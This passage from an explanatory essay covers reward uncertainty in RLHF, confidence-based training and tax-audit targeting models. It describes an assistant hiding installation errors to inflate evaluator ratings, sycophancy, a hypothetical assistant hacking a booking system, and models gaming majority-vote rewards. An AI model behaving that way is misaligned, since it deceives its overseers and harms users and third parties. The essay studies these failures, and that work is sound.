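| Mean minus one standard deviation | 4.4 | 4.2 | Familiar |
| Mean minus half the variance | 4.8 | 3 | Familiar |
| Lowest score | 4 | 3 | Familiar |

The penalty reverses the order here, much as it made option A beat option B. With β at 1, the unusual answer's share after training is 45% without the penalty and 8% when one standard deviation is subtracted, below the 10% it had before training.

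Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all of Coste and colleagues' rules from a single formula. They imagine an opponent who can make the possible scores worse than the reward model predicts, but who pays more the further they depart from its predictions. The cautious score is then

−β · ln(average of exp(−r/β)),

where r runs over the possible scores. When β is very large, the opponent can change almost nothing and the result is the mean. When β is close to zero, the result is the lowest score. If the possible scores follow a bell curve, the result is the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. For the unusual answer above, with β at 1, the exact formula gives about 4.5 and the bell-curve version gives 3, so an approximation can be much more cautious than the formula intends.

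Hahami and colleagues also show that a variance estimate from five models is typically off by about 71% of the true value. An answer may therefore get a large penalty mostly by chance. Their paper has no experiments. It includes a second derivation, without an opponent, that adds the variance term instead of subtracting it, so probability theory alone doesn't require caution. The case for caution depends on how likely the policy is to exploit the reward model's errors.

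### Agreement and shared mistakes

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with ensembles of five reward models. In one version, they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-n sampling of up to 12,500 answers, both the variance penalty and the lowest-score rule prevented the gold score from falling. Ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

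In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the fall but prevented it only when combined with a small drift penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a drift penalty of 0.2 to prevent it, and that made the final policy much worse. The variance penalty also kept the policy close to answers on which the reward models agreed. With noisy labels, the variance among the five models rose about 2.5-fold when training used their mean score, but only about 20% with the variance penalty.

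Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons and reached a less hopeful conclusion. Ensembles helped, but the plain mean usually did about as well as any other rule for combining scores, so most of the gain came from averaging, not from penalizing disagreement. In a test of best-of-n sampling on summaries of Reddit posts, using the largest reward models, an ensemble whose members had separate initial training chose summaries that beat the starting model's 90% of the time. The figure was 87.3% when the members shared their initial training and 85.3% for the average single reward model.

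Every member of the ensemble made some of the same mistakes. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, it came to write about half of its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the human comparisons were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length. Training for factual accuracy made news summaries shorter and removed numbers from them.

An ensemble's spread measures how much a score depends on the random details of training, so it doesn't reveal errors that the data or the training method causes in every member. If all the reward models overrate lists, the spread stays small and the penalty subtracts almost nothing. Adding more reward models of the same kind would not necessarily help.

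### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, make the reward model cautious without estimating uncertainty for each answer. In each round, they find the answers the reward model currently scores highest. They then lower those scores relative to the scores of ordinary answers as far as the human comparisons allow, so an answer keeps a high score only if the data support it.

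They tested this on Reddit summaries, using models with a billion parameters, and had a larger language model judge whether each summary was better than a human's.

| Reward model | Drift penalty | Summaries judged better than a human's | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

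Removing the drift penalty severely hurt performance with the ordinary reward model but improved it with the pessimistic one. A good policy existed far from the starting model, and the drift penalty had kept training away from it. But the best pessimistic result was only 0.6 points above the ordinary method's, so on this task pessimism mainly replaced the drift penalty. Pessimism made a bigger difference when the task was to continue a film review in a positive tone and another model supplied the true score. The pessimistic method scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for the ordinary method and 95.0 for the best other method.

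In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) penalize unusual answers directly. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on a language model's typical answers to school maths problems. The network predicts badly on answers unlike these, so its error serves as the uncertainty estimate. They generate up to 512 answers per problem and choose among them by the reward model's score, by typicality (the lowest prediction error), or by a combination of the two. The table gives the highest accuracy each method reached with any number of answers, followed by its accuracy with 512.

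| Test | Reward model alone | Typicality alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On both harder tests, the reward model had become badly misleading, and ignoring it and picking the most typical answer worked best. Some of the benefit may come from formatting, though. Yu and colleagues explain that most answers to the easier problems contained the right number, but some didn't follow the required format, and the penalty filtered those out.

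Pan and colleagues' distributional reward model predicts a range of scores, and they calibrate the width of that range on separate data. They tested it and an ensemble on the half of the answers for which each one's predictions were most certain, and an ordinary reward model on randomly chosen answers. On the HelpSteer dataset, the distributional model explained 54% of the variation in ratings, the ensemble 40% and the ordinary model 36%. On the UltraFeedback dataset, the figures were 79%, 63% and 56%.

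Pan and colleagues designed the method to reduce the influence of uncertain answers in GRPO, but they report no results from training a language model with it. Their measurements also exclude the half of the answers that the reward model was least certain about, where good but unusual answers would be most likely to appear.

### The pull toward familiar answers

Reward models can disagree about a bad answer because some of them overrate it, or about a good answer because it is rare in the data. A penalty for disagreement applies equally to both. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) explicitly penalizes unfamiliar answers, those whose internal features lie far from what is typical of the starting model, on the grounds that the reward model is less certain about them.

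This pull affects the choice among answers to the same prompt. If every answer to a question about a rare disease is equally uncertain, the penalty subtracts the same amount from each and the policy doesn't change. But some answers are likely to be less uncertain than others. Advice to see a doctor fits thousands of questions and probably appears often in the data, whereas detailed advice about the disease appears rarely. The penalty would then favour the general answer, even for someone who has already seen three doctors. People with unusual questions would probably lose the most, though this is a prediction from the formula, not an experimental result.

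There is some evidence that staying close to the starting model can reduce quality. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, adding the drift penalty to the pessimistic reward model lowered performance by 4.8 percentage points. Yu and colleagues criticize an earlier cautious version of best-of-n sampling for excluding better answers that are slightly unusual. That version kept performance from falling as the number of answers grew, but it seldom beat ordinary best-of-n sampling with a well-chosen number of answers. In image generation, *GARDO* (2025) reports that the usual drift penalty often discourages models from discovering new kinds of high-reward images, and applies the penalty selectively according to uncertainty.

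These results concern limits on drift, but the evidence on uncertainty penalties is more favourable. Coste and colleagues found that the cautious rules matched or beat a single reward model at every strength of drift penalty they tried. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, a penalty trained only on school maths still helped on an unfamiliar reasoning test. But those problems had definite correct answers, and typicality may be a much worse guide when someone wants personal advice or an original story.

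None of these language-model experiments tested whether an uncertainty penalty makes answers less varied or less suitable for people with unusual needs, and none measured harm. A direct test would group prompts by how well the human comparisons cover them, train one policy with the penalty and one without, and have people rate both policies' answers for suitability and harm within each group of prompts. An overall average could hide a serious loss on rare prompts. If rare prompts made up 2% of the total and their ratings fell by 10 points, a 1-point gain on the rest would still raise the average by 0.78 points.

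The penalty would cause the same kind of failure as the drone's only if harm were also greater where the reward models are more certain. Flattery is a plausible case. Hahami and colleagues list sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, among the known results of optimizing a reward model too far. If every member of an ensemble overrates flattery, the penalty lowers the score of a franker, less common answer but not that of the flattering one. Researchers could measure whether reward models agree more about flattery than about frankness.

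### When caution is provably good

The theoretical case for penalizing uncertainty comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of data and can't try anything new. Suppose one treatment worked in 7,000 of 10,000 recorded cases, and twenty rare treatments, each with a true success rate of 30%, were tried only four times each. There is an 83% chance that at least one of the rare treatments worked three or more times, which makes it look better than the common one. An agent that trusts the raw averages will then choose a bad treatment.

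A cautious agent could subtract 1/√n from each average, where n is the number of cases. The common treatment then scores 0.70 − 0.01 = 0.69, and a rare one with a perfect record scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The cautious agent chooses correctly every time because the best treatment has many recorded cases. But if a rare treatment worked 90% of the time, the agent would still reject it, and the success rate would be 20 percentage points lower than it could be. The agent would never discover the mistake because it learns only from old records.

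Xu and colleagues prove a result of this kind for pessimistic reward models. With high probability, their policy falls short of any other policy that the data cover by at most an amount proportional to

(C² + 1) / √N,

where N is the number of comparisons and C measures how poorly the data cover the other policy. More precisely, a high C means that a reward model could misjudge that policy badly while making only small errors on the data. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound. Increasing C from 1 to 3 makes it five times larger, and it would take 25 times as many comparisons to make up for that. If the data don't cover the other policy at all, C is infinite and the theorem promises nothing.

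The pessimistic policy is therefore close to the best of the well-covered policies, but these may all be mediocre. The proof also assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward, and it compares only policies that select the best of n answers from the same starting model. The true reward here is whatever people's comparisons express, so the guarantee doesn't protect against harms that evaluators can't see.

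### A robot that went around the lava

*Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Smitha Milli and colleagues, describes an early test of reward uncertainty in which a simulated robot crosses a map. In its example, a designer writes a reward for travelling over dirt and grass but doesn't think of lava, because none of the maps used during design contains any. A robot that optimizes the reward exactly as written may drive through lava on a new map.

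Their robot instead treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. It considers many possible true rewards and gives more weight to those under which the written reward would have produced good behaviour on the original maps. This narrows down the values of dirt and grass, but not the value of lava, since no choice on those maps depended on it. When the robot planned cautiously, giving weight to the worse possibilities, it avoided the lava.

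Uncertainty alone would not have kept the robot out of the lava. Suppose the route through the lava saves 2 points, and the lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10. The lava is worth 0 on average, so a robot that maximizes expected reward drives through it and expects to gain 2. Driving through loses 8 in the worst case, so a robot that plans for the worst case goes around. It would also go around if the unfamiliar terrain were a safe bridge.

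Caution prevented damage in this test because the dangerous terrain was also the unfamiliar terrain. In the drone's case, the harm occurs at the colony. If its designers had tested it mainly over colonies, open ground would be the unfamiliar terrain, and an uncertainty penalty would further favor flying to the colony.

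## Training models on what evaluators see or on their own confidence

An uncertainty penalty favours well-confirmed answers by lowering the scores of the others, but some training methods reward confirmation more directly. If people judge a model's work from an incomplete record, training favours work that looks good in that record. Developers can also use the model's own confidence as the reward, which favours high-confidence answers whether or not they are right. Experiments show that both signals can shift a model from good results towards ones that are easy to confirm, though the harm in those experiments was mostly failed software installations and wrong answers to maths problems.

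### Judging an assistant by its log

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses reinforcement learning from human feedback when the evaluator can only partly observe what happened. The evaluator reads a log of each session, forms a belief about what the assistant did, and prefers the session that seems more valuable given that belief. Standard training treats these choices as if the evaluator had seen everything, so with enough comparisons it learns how valuable each session appears to be and selects the policy that looks best.

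In the main example, an assistant installs drivers for a graphics card, which is worth 1, and can then try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs use the card. CUDA adds 10 if the installation succeeds and subtracts 5 if it fails. The assistant can also suppress error messages so that a failure leaves no trace. The user dislikes this, so a hidden failure subtracts 6 instead of 5. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator can't tell whether the assistant stopped after the drivers or hid a failure.

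Suppose the installation succeeds half the time, and the evaluator thinks a silent log is equally likely to mean a success or a hidden failure. The evaluator then values a silent log at −2, the average of 1 for a success and −5 for a hidden failure, and a visible failure at −4. Hiding a failure therefore raises the evaluator's estimate by 2 but lowers the true value by 1. The table compares this case with one in which the installation succeeds 10% of the time and the evaluator is 90% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure.

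| Policy | True value (50% success) | Apparent value | True value (10% success) | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA, errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA, errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the 50% case, training selects the policy that hides errors, although showing them gives better results. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation: the policy looks better than the truly best one and makes the evaluator overestimate its results by more. Here the overestimate averages 1.5. Training stops favoring hidden errors only when the evaluator puts the chance that silence means a hidden failure above 5/6.

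In the 10% case, the assistant should stop after installing the drivers. But the evaluator is so suspicious of silence that training selects a visible installation, which will probably fail and is worth 3.5 less than stopping. This is overjustification, in which a policy gives up real value and the evaluator underestimates its results by less.

Hiding an error resembles sensor tampering because it changes what the evaluator sees but not the outcome. The visible installation is more like the drone's trip to the colony, since the log is accurate but the assistant makes a worse choice to get a clear reading. Unlike the drone's objective, the assistant's objective counts the failure in full, but the evaluator's suspicion of a silent log outweighs it.

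Overjustification can also take the form of tedious detail, as when a software library installs silently unless the assistant turns on a long log that the user would rather not read. Compared with not trying, a success is worth 5 and a failure −1, and the long log lowers the value of a success by 1. If installation succeeds half the time, the quiet method is worth 2 on average and the long log 1.5. An evaluator who thinks silence means success only 10% of the time, and no attempt otherwise, will value the quiet method at −0.25, so training selects the long log. If the evaluator raises that 10% to 90%, doing nothing looks worth 4.5, and training selects that.

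Lang and colleagues prove that these two failures cover every case in which training selects a policy that isn't truly best, as long as the same events always produce the same log. In such a case, the selected policy must look better than the best one while being worth less, so the gap between its apparent and true value must be larger. That gap equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate, so the selected policy must have more overestimation or less underestimation than the best one. The theorem doesn't give the size of the loss. It assumes the evaluator doesn't know the assistant's policy, since a perfect reasoner who knew it would make no error on average.

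They tested these examples with a simulated evaluator, and training switched between policies almost exactly where the theory predicted. They also tried correcting for what the evaluator believes. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes the alternative as using a knowingly wrong model and hoping for the best. The correction led to the truly best policy in three of four tests. It failed in the 50% case above because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so no number of comparisons can reveal which the user prefers.

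The researchers chose the numbers for the losses in these examples. *RLHS* (2025) points out that the analysis doesn't examine how such deception affects users in the real world. *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (Dragan, 2024) describes a hypothetical assistant asked to book a table at a full restaurant. The assistant hacks the booking system and replaces another customer's name, and the user sees the reservation and approves. As with the drone's culls, the success is real and easy to confirm, but the objective leaves out the person harmed.

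There is better evidence that evaluators can be misled in practice. Dragan describes a study that used a task with a known measure of success. Training on human feedback raised evaluators' ratings, but actual performance fell.

### Hiding information for good reasons

An incomplete record isn't always a sign of deception. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study an assistant that shares a person's goals but has to learn what they are, when neither can see everything. They define observation interference as taking an action that gives the person less information than another available action with the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward.

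An assistant that shares the person's goals may have good reason to reveal failures. Suppose an installation succeeds half the time, and the person then decides whether to run an experiment worth 1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, the person shouldn't run the experiment, because it loses 0.5 on average. With a log, the person runs it only after a success and gains 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore turns on logging, since it is trying to improve the result rather than the person's opinion of it.

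But such an assistant can also have reasons to withhold information. If it knows which versions of a package will work on the person's computer, it may remove the others from the list so that the person picks a working version without having to know about the change. The assistant no longer has this reason if it can explain which versions work, though explanations take time and people may misunderstand them.

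Withholding details can also prevent mistakes. In one example, a person chooses between two settings, one worth 0 and the other equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A manual gives the exact values, while a short summary identifies only the better setting. Emmons and colleagues assume people make more mistakes when options seem close in value. By their formula, the person gets 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. The summary's advantage is small and depends on this model of human error.

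Their remaining case is harder to call benign. An assistant is trying to learn which of two kinds of computer a person prefers, but only one kind is available. It makes one machine look like the other kind and observes which one the person picks. This could help it make better choices later, but it misinforms the person about the options. Emmons and colleagues prove that the incentive to do this disappears if the person can communicate preferences directly.

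They also simulated a choice among five products in which the person and the assistant each knew different things about the products. If the assistant had no information of its own, each product it hid lowered the average result. The more it knew, the more products it was best to hide. When the person chose almost at random, the best policy was for the assistant to hide four of the five, which meant making the choice itself. Missing information alone therefore can't show that a model is inflating its results. Showing that also requires knowing what the person believed and whether the omission led to a better outcome.

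### Confidence as a reward

Developers can use the model's own confidence as the reward instead of an outside evaluator. This saves the cost of expert answers and may be the only option for problems nobody knows how to solve. These methods measure how sure the model is of its words, or how often it repeats an answer. They differ from asking a model to grade itself, as Africa and Ting's experiment did, which led to badly inflated grades.

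A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Entropy minimization rewards the model when the average entropy of these probabilities is low, much as Roy and Thrun's planner rewarded a robot for being sure of its position. Self-certainty measures how far the probabilities are from being equal. For each token the model writes, it is

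−(1/V) · Σ log(V·pⱼ),

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and pⱼ is the probability of token j. The reward is the average over the whole response. Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, and their probabilities change from 90% and 10% to 99% and 1%. Entropy falls from 0.47 to 0.08 bits and self-certainty rises from 0.74 to 2.33. Entropy can't go below zero, but self-certainty can rise without limit as the unlikely tokens become ever less likely.

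Majority voting uses only final answers. The model answers each question many times, and each response gets a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise. The most common answer doesn't need a majority. This method requires short answers that a program can compare, so it can't be used for essays.

Three papers from 2025 reported large gains with these rewards. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues) applied entropy minimization to six models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues) used self-certainty. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues) took a vote among 64 responses to each question. In the table, AIME is a set of 30 difficult competition problems, and GPQA tests advanced science.

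| Reward | Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low entropy | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | 11.0% | 27.0% |
| Low entropy | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH500 | 76.2% | 82.3% |
| Self-certainty | Qwen2.5-3B | MATH500 | 54.4% | 61.2% |
| Majority vote | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2024 | 12.9% | 40.2% |
| Majority vote | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 46.7% | 83.4% |
| Majority vote | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPQA | 29.1% | 27.7% |

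Zhao and colleagues trained on separate problems. In the other rows, the model trained on the test questions themselves, without the answers.

Some of the improvement has little to do with confidence. Prabhudesai and colleagues' entropy reward raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average score on five tests from 50.2% to 57.7%. Rewarding the model only for putting answers in the required format raised the average to 52.8%, and so did rewarding it at random. About a third of the gain therefore required no information about which answers were right. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) lists contamination, where a model has already seen the test material, as another possible source of gains. It also says that the conditions under which training without correct answers works are unsettled.

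Models can also improve by giving their most common answer more consistently. At the start of Zuo and colleagues' AIME experiment, a model that always gave its most common answer would have scored 37%. Training brought the score to 40.2%. On another maths test, however, a smaller model finished more than 20 points above what its most common answers would have scored at the start, so consistency can't explain all of the improvement.

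Zuo and colleagues also report that 92% of the individual rewards in the AIME experiment were correct at the start, even though most of the winning answers were wrong. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that the most common answer made up only 16.6% of responses, and a wrong answer that loses the vote correctly gets zero whether or not the winner is right. But the 92% figure overstates the quality of the rewards, because whenever the winner is wrong, every response that earns a point is wrong too.

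The method also helped most with easy questions. When Zuo and colleagues trained a smaller model separately on each difficulty level of MATH500, its accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2% on the easiest level and from 22.3% to 39.2% on the hardest. Its responses to the easiest questions became 73% shorter, so part of that improvement may have come from learning to finish an answer properly.

### When every answer becomes the same

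*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that majority-vote training drives a model towards always giving the answer it was most likely to give at the start, right or wrong. Suppose the right answer gets 40% of the votes and the most popular wrong answer gets 30% on half of the questions, and these figures are reversed on the other half. If training follows the leading answer, average accuracy rises from 35% to 50%, but the model will never solve the second half of the questions, each of which it used to get right 30% of the time.

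*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a cycle in which a popular wrong answer earns rewards and gains a larger share of the next vote. More votes don't help if the error is systematic, and *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says systematic errors are especially likely on complex tasks.

Training on many questions can produce a more complete collapse. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority votes on three sets of maths problems. The model's accuracy on separate tests peaked at about double its level before training. On two of the sets, this roughly matched the peak of a model trained on correct answers.

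On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then fell sharply. As it fell, agreement among the model's responses and the model's KL divergence from the starting model both jumped. The responses had become nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. This earned the maximum training reward, because identical answers always match the majority vote.

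*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives a stranger example from a smaller Qwen model trained on science questions. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, the model correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the correct formula for the maximum speed of a wheel and again answered 0. Both responses received full reward because all the other responses to the same question also answered 0. The model could still solve the problems, but training had taught it to give an answer that reliably earned reward.

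Entropy minimization has a similar weakness in principle. A response that repeats a single character with near certainty has almost no entropy, so it would earn nearly the highest possible reward.

Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to delay or avoid the collapse. One was to stop training early. Accuracy peaked at about the same time on different tests, so checking it on just 1% of the problems, using known answers, was enough to choose a good stopping point. Another was to hold the vote once, using the original model, and keep those labels fixed. This made training much more stable with similar accuracy, because a model that gave the same answer to every problem would no longer match most of the labels. This method doesn't correct labels that the original vote got wrong.

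Training only on the easiest third of the DAPO problems also prevented collapse through three passes over the data, apparently because solving an easy problem is easier than learning to ignore it. The researchers could select these problems without knowing the answers by choosing those on which the model's repeated answers agreed most often. Accuracy on the separate tests approached that of a model trained on the full set with correct answers, but this remedy works by excluding the problems on which the model is least confident.

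Training on very small sets of questions was also safer. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on the 30 AIME problems, the model soon gave the same answer every time it saw a given problem, but accuracy stayed high. They suggest that the model had nothing left to learn, because when every response to a question gets the same reward, none is better than average and the model stops changing. With thousands of new questions, the model can keep increasing its agreement, and the simplest way to do that is to give the same answer to every question.

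Later work has tried to catch the problem sooner or make agreement a more reliable sign of correctness. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks how dominant the leading answer to each problem is and how often it changes, and intervenes when needed. The tool-verification method checks candidate answers with outside tools, which can stop a popular wrong answer from winning. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that ordinary majority voting led to sharp declines in three Qwen models, while a method that also used rephrased questions remained stable. Rephrasing makes a misreading of one wording less likely to spread, but it would not expose a model that answered 0 to everything, because its answers would still agree.

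These studies are strong evidence that training a model on agreement can make confirmation nearly certain. They are weak evidence about harm, because the measured effect is lower accuracy on maths and science questions, and an answer of 0 grams of sugar is more useless than dangerous. The collapse also differs from the drone's failure because agreement stops indicating that an answer is right, whereas the drone's confirmed culls are still real.

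### Training on what a program can check

The usual alternative to these methods is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program compares each answer with a known solution or runs tests on the code a model writes. This replaces the model's opinion of its work with an outside check, but it limits training to tasks that have one. Capability might therefore shift towards checkable tasks, just as teachers who earn bonuses for test scores may neglect students' curiosity. Teachers have to divide limited time between these goals, however, whereas learning one task can make a model better at another.

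Zhao and colleagues provided some evidence on this by training Qwen2.5-3B on maths problems with different rewards, then testing it on other tasks. AlpacaEval is the hardest of these to check because another language model judges how well responses follow open-ended instructions.

| Test | Before | Trained on correct answers | Trained on majority votes | Trained on self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
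| GSM8K (school maths) | 67.3% | 82.6% | 82.0% | 79.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (writing code) | 9.3% | 8.5% | 8.6% | 15.3% |
| CRUXEval (predicting a program's output) | 23.6% | 34.1% | 29.9% | 41.6% |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 37.7% | 40.3% | 39.8% | 37.9% |
| AlpacaEval (following instructions) | 3.7% | 6.9% | 6.2% | 7.1% |

Training on correct maths answers nearly doubled the model's AlpacaEval score, which suggests that training on checkable tasks doesn't have to make a model worse at open-ended ones. It didn't improve the model's ability to write code, even though a program can check code too. In this case, whether a task was checkable did not determine whether the gains transferred to it.

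Training on self-certainty led to better results on both coding tests. Zhao and colleagues credit this to rewarding the whole response instead of only the final answer. But the comparison used one small model. The pattern was different in an even smaller one, where training on correct maths answers raised the LiveCodeBench score from zero to 5.6%. Before training, that model produced mostly repetitive text, so almost any training that made it coherent might have helped.

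Zuo and colleagues also found that training on one test improved scores on others. But all of those tests had short answers that a program could compare, so the result doesn't show whether the improvement would transfer to tasks without such answers.

Even when a task can be checked, the check may miss what matters. Dragan describes a hypothetical coding model that learns to write code that passes its tests and gets approved but shows subtle faults once people use it. Such a model could improve on the tests and still cause more damage afterwards. None of these transfer experiments tracked what happened when people used a model's code, and only AlpacaEval measured open-ended work, so they can't rule out a loss of quality that neither a program nor another language model would detect.

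## Tax audits and police patrols

Many tax agencies and police forces decide whom to check by using statistical models to find the people most likely to have done something wrong. Being checked can itself harm people. Someone under audit may have to wait for a refund they need for rent, even if the audit correctly finds a mistake. Tax records allow an unusually clean test of what happens when a model selects the surest cases, because researchers can apply different objectives to the same returns.

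### One set of returns, several objectives

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, has used models since the 1970s to predict which tax returns contain misreporting. Its ordinary audits are poor data for testing such models. Suppose the agency audits only restaurant owners who report unusually low incomes, and finds errors in 60% of their returns. It still wouldn't know the error rate for restaurant owners who report typical incomes, or for dentists. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where outcomes are known only for the cases someone chose to examine. A model trained on these records may learn the agency's past assumptions about who misreports as well as actual patterns of misreporting.

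Random audits avoid the problem because a return's chance of selection doesn't depend on whether it looks suspicious. The IRS runs a research programme that checks a random sample of returns almost line by line. It samples some kinds of taxpayers more heavily than others, but researchers can correct for this by weighting each return by the number of taxpayers it represents.

Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, used about 71,900 of these audits from 2010 to 2014. They counted a return as a significant misreport if it understated the tax due by more than $200. Such misreports became more common as income rose, and the average amount understated was largest in the top tenth of incomes. But in 2014, the agency's actual audit rate was higher for the lowest earners than for any other group except people earning nearly $1 million.

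The researchers trained several models on three quarters of the random audits and tested them on the rest. Each model could select about 1.1 million returns a year, or 0.644%, the average audit rate in those years. Some were classifiers, which ranked returns by the probability of a significant misreport. Others ranked them by the expected amount of missing tax.

These rankings can differ. Suppose one return has a 97% chance of understating the tax by $2,000, and another has a 75% chance of understating it by $12,000. The expected understatements are $1,940 and $9,000, but a classifier picks the first return because it is more likely to understate the tax. Similarly, an agent trying to meet a low target picks a safe option over a better one.

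| Ranked by | Model | Tax found | Audits finding no significant misreport | Cost to the IRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Linear discriminant analysis | $6.07 billion | 12.8% | $0.21 billion |
| Probability | Random forest | $3.05 billion | 3.5% | $0.08 billion |
| Probability | Gradient boosting | $4.05 billion | 4.2% | $0.08 billion |
| Amount | Random forest | $10.22 billion | 23.3% | $0.50 billion |
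| Amount | Gradient boosting | $10.20 billion | 20.0% | $0.50 billion |

Linear discriminant analysis is a simple method similar to the one the IRS has traditionally used. The other two methods combine many decision trees and can learn more complicated patterns. This made them much better classifiers, but they moved audits towards lower and middle incomes. The random forest classifier selected nobody in the top fifth of incomes for audit and found half as much tax as the simple model.

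Ranking by amount moved the audits to high-income taxpayers and, for the random forest, raised the tax found per audit from about $2,700 to $9,100. More of the audits found no significant misreport, and each audit cost the agency more, but revenue after costs was still over three times as high. An agency that judged its models by how often an audit finds a misreport would have chosen the one that raised less revenue.

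Black and colleagues explain that a classifier can shift audits from high earners to people with lower incomes simply because lower earners' misreports are easier to predict. This is similar to the drone's bias toward the colony. Over 96% of the classifier's choices were correct, so its confidence was justified, but making it more accurate made its choice of targets worse.

Raising the $200 cut-off helped only when the increase was very large. At $5,000, the random forest classifier focused even more on lower incomes. At $10,000, it switched almost entirely to high incomes and found $10.1 billion in tax, but 64% of its audits found no significant misreport. Predicting the amount directly found about as much tax with far fewer wasted audits.

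The researchers also tried restricting the classifier's choices. When they trained it to catch misreporters at the same rate in every income group, the tax it found fell to $0.69 billion. When they instead required that audit rates never fall as income rises, it found $3.00 billion, less than a third of what the same type of model found by predicting amounts.

### When cheap audits win

Those comparisons fixed the number of audits. Black and colleagues then fixed the agency's spending instead, at $125 million, and ranked taxpayers by the expected return on each dollar spent auditing them. Almost all the audits went to people with low incomes, whichever model made the predictions. The researchers estimated that audits in the top tenth of incomes can cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits.

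This is the search theorists' rule for looking in boxes one at a time, with dollars in place of hours. It did very well by its own standard, finding $21.1 billion using the random forest's predicted amounts. When the agency worked down the same predictions from the largest amount until the $125 million ran out, it found only $2.2 billion. Predicting the amount therefore doesn't protect people with low incomes if the agency then divides it by the cost of the audit.

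That cost does not include what the audit costs the taxpayer. At $25 per audit, for example, the agency's budget would pay for five million audits. About 35% of the audits under this plan found no significant misreport, which would be 1.75 million people. The plan with 1.1 million audits and the same type of model had about 260,000 such audits.

The $21.1 billion is probably also too high. It combines the tax found in research audits, which check nearly everything on a return, with the costs of ordinary audits. Many ordinary audits are letters about a single issue, and a letter that costs $25 and asks where a child lives won't uncover hidden business income.

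Earlier work found that even the random audits miss some evasion by high earners, so the advantage of auditing them may be larger than the table shows. Black and colleagues had no access to the exact models the IRS uses. The simple model they tested chose more high earners than low earners, so the agency's traditional method may not have caused its focus on low incomes. They also did not measure the burden on taxpayers, which could be heavier for the rich or for the poor. A wealthy person's audit can be more involved, but a poor person may struggle to find the right documents while going without a refund.

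### Choosing which mistakes to find

The IRS may also look for the wrong kind of mistake. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues examined 148 million tax returns for 2014 and about 780,000 audits in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2024). The IRS doesn't record race, so they estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from the person's name and neighbourhood. They calculated the racial gap in audit rates in two ways, one likely to understate it and the other likely to overstate it. Voter records from North Carolina, where most voters state their race, supported treating the two figures as lower and upper limits.

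By these estimates, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The lower figure corresponds to audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others.

Much of the gap concerns the Earned Income Tax Credit, which can pay workers with low and moderate incomes even if they owe no tax. In 2014 it was worth up to $6,143 for a family with three or more children. The IRS audits people who claim the credit over four times as often as other taxpayers, and Black taxpayers are more likely to claim it. This accounts for about a fifth of the gap in the researchers' main breakdown. Around 70% arises because the IRS audits Black claimants more often than other claimants, although other ways of dividing up the gap put that share between 32% and 83%.

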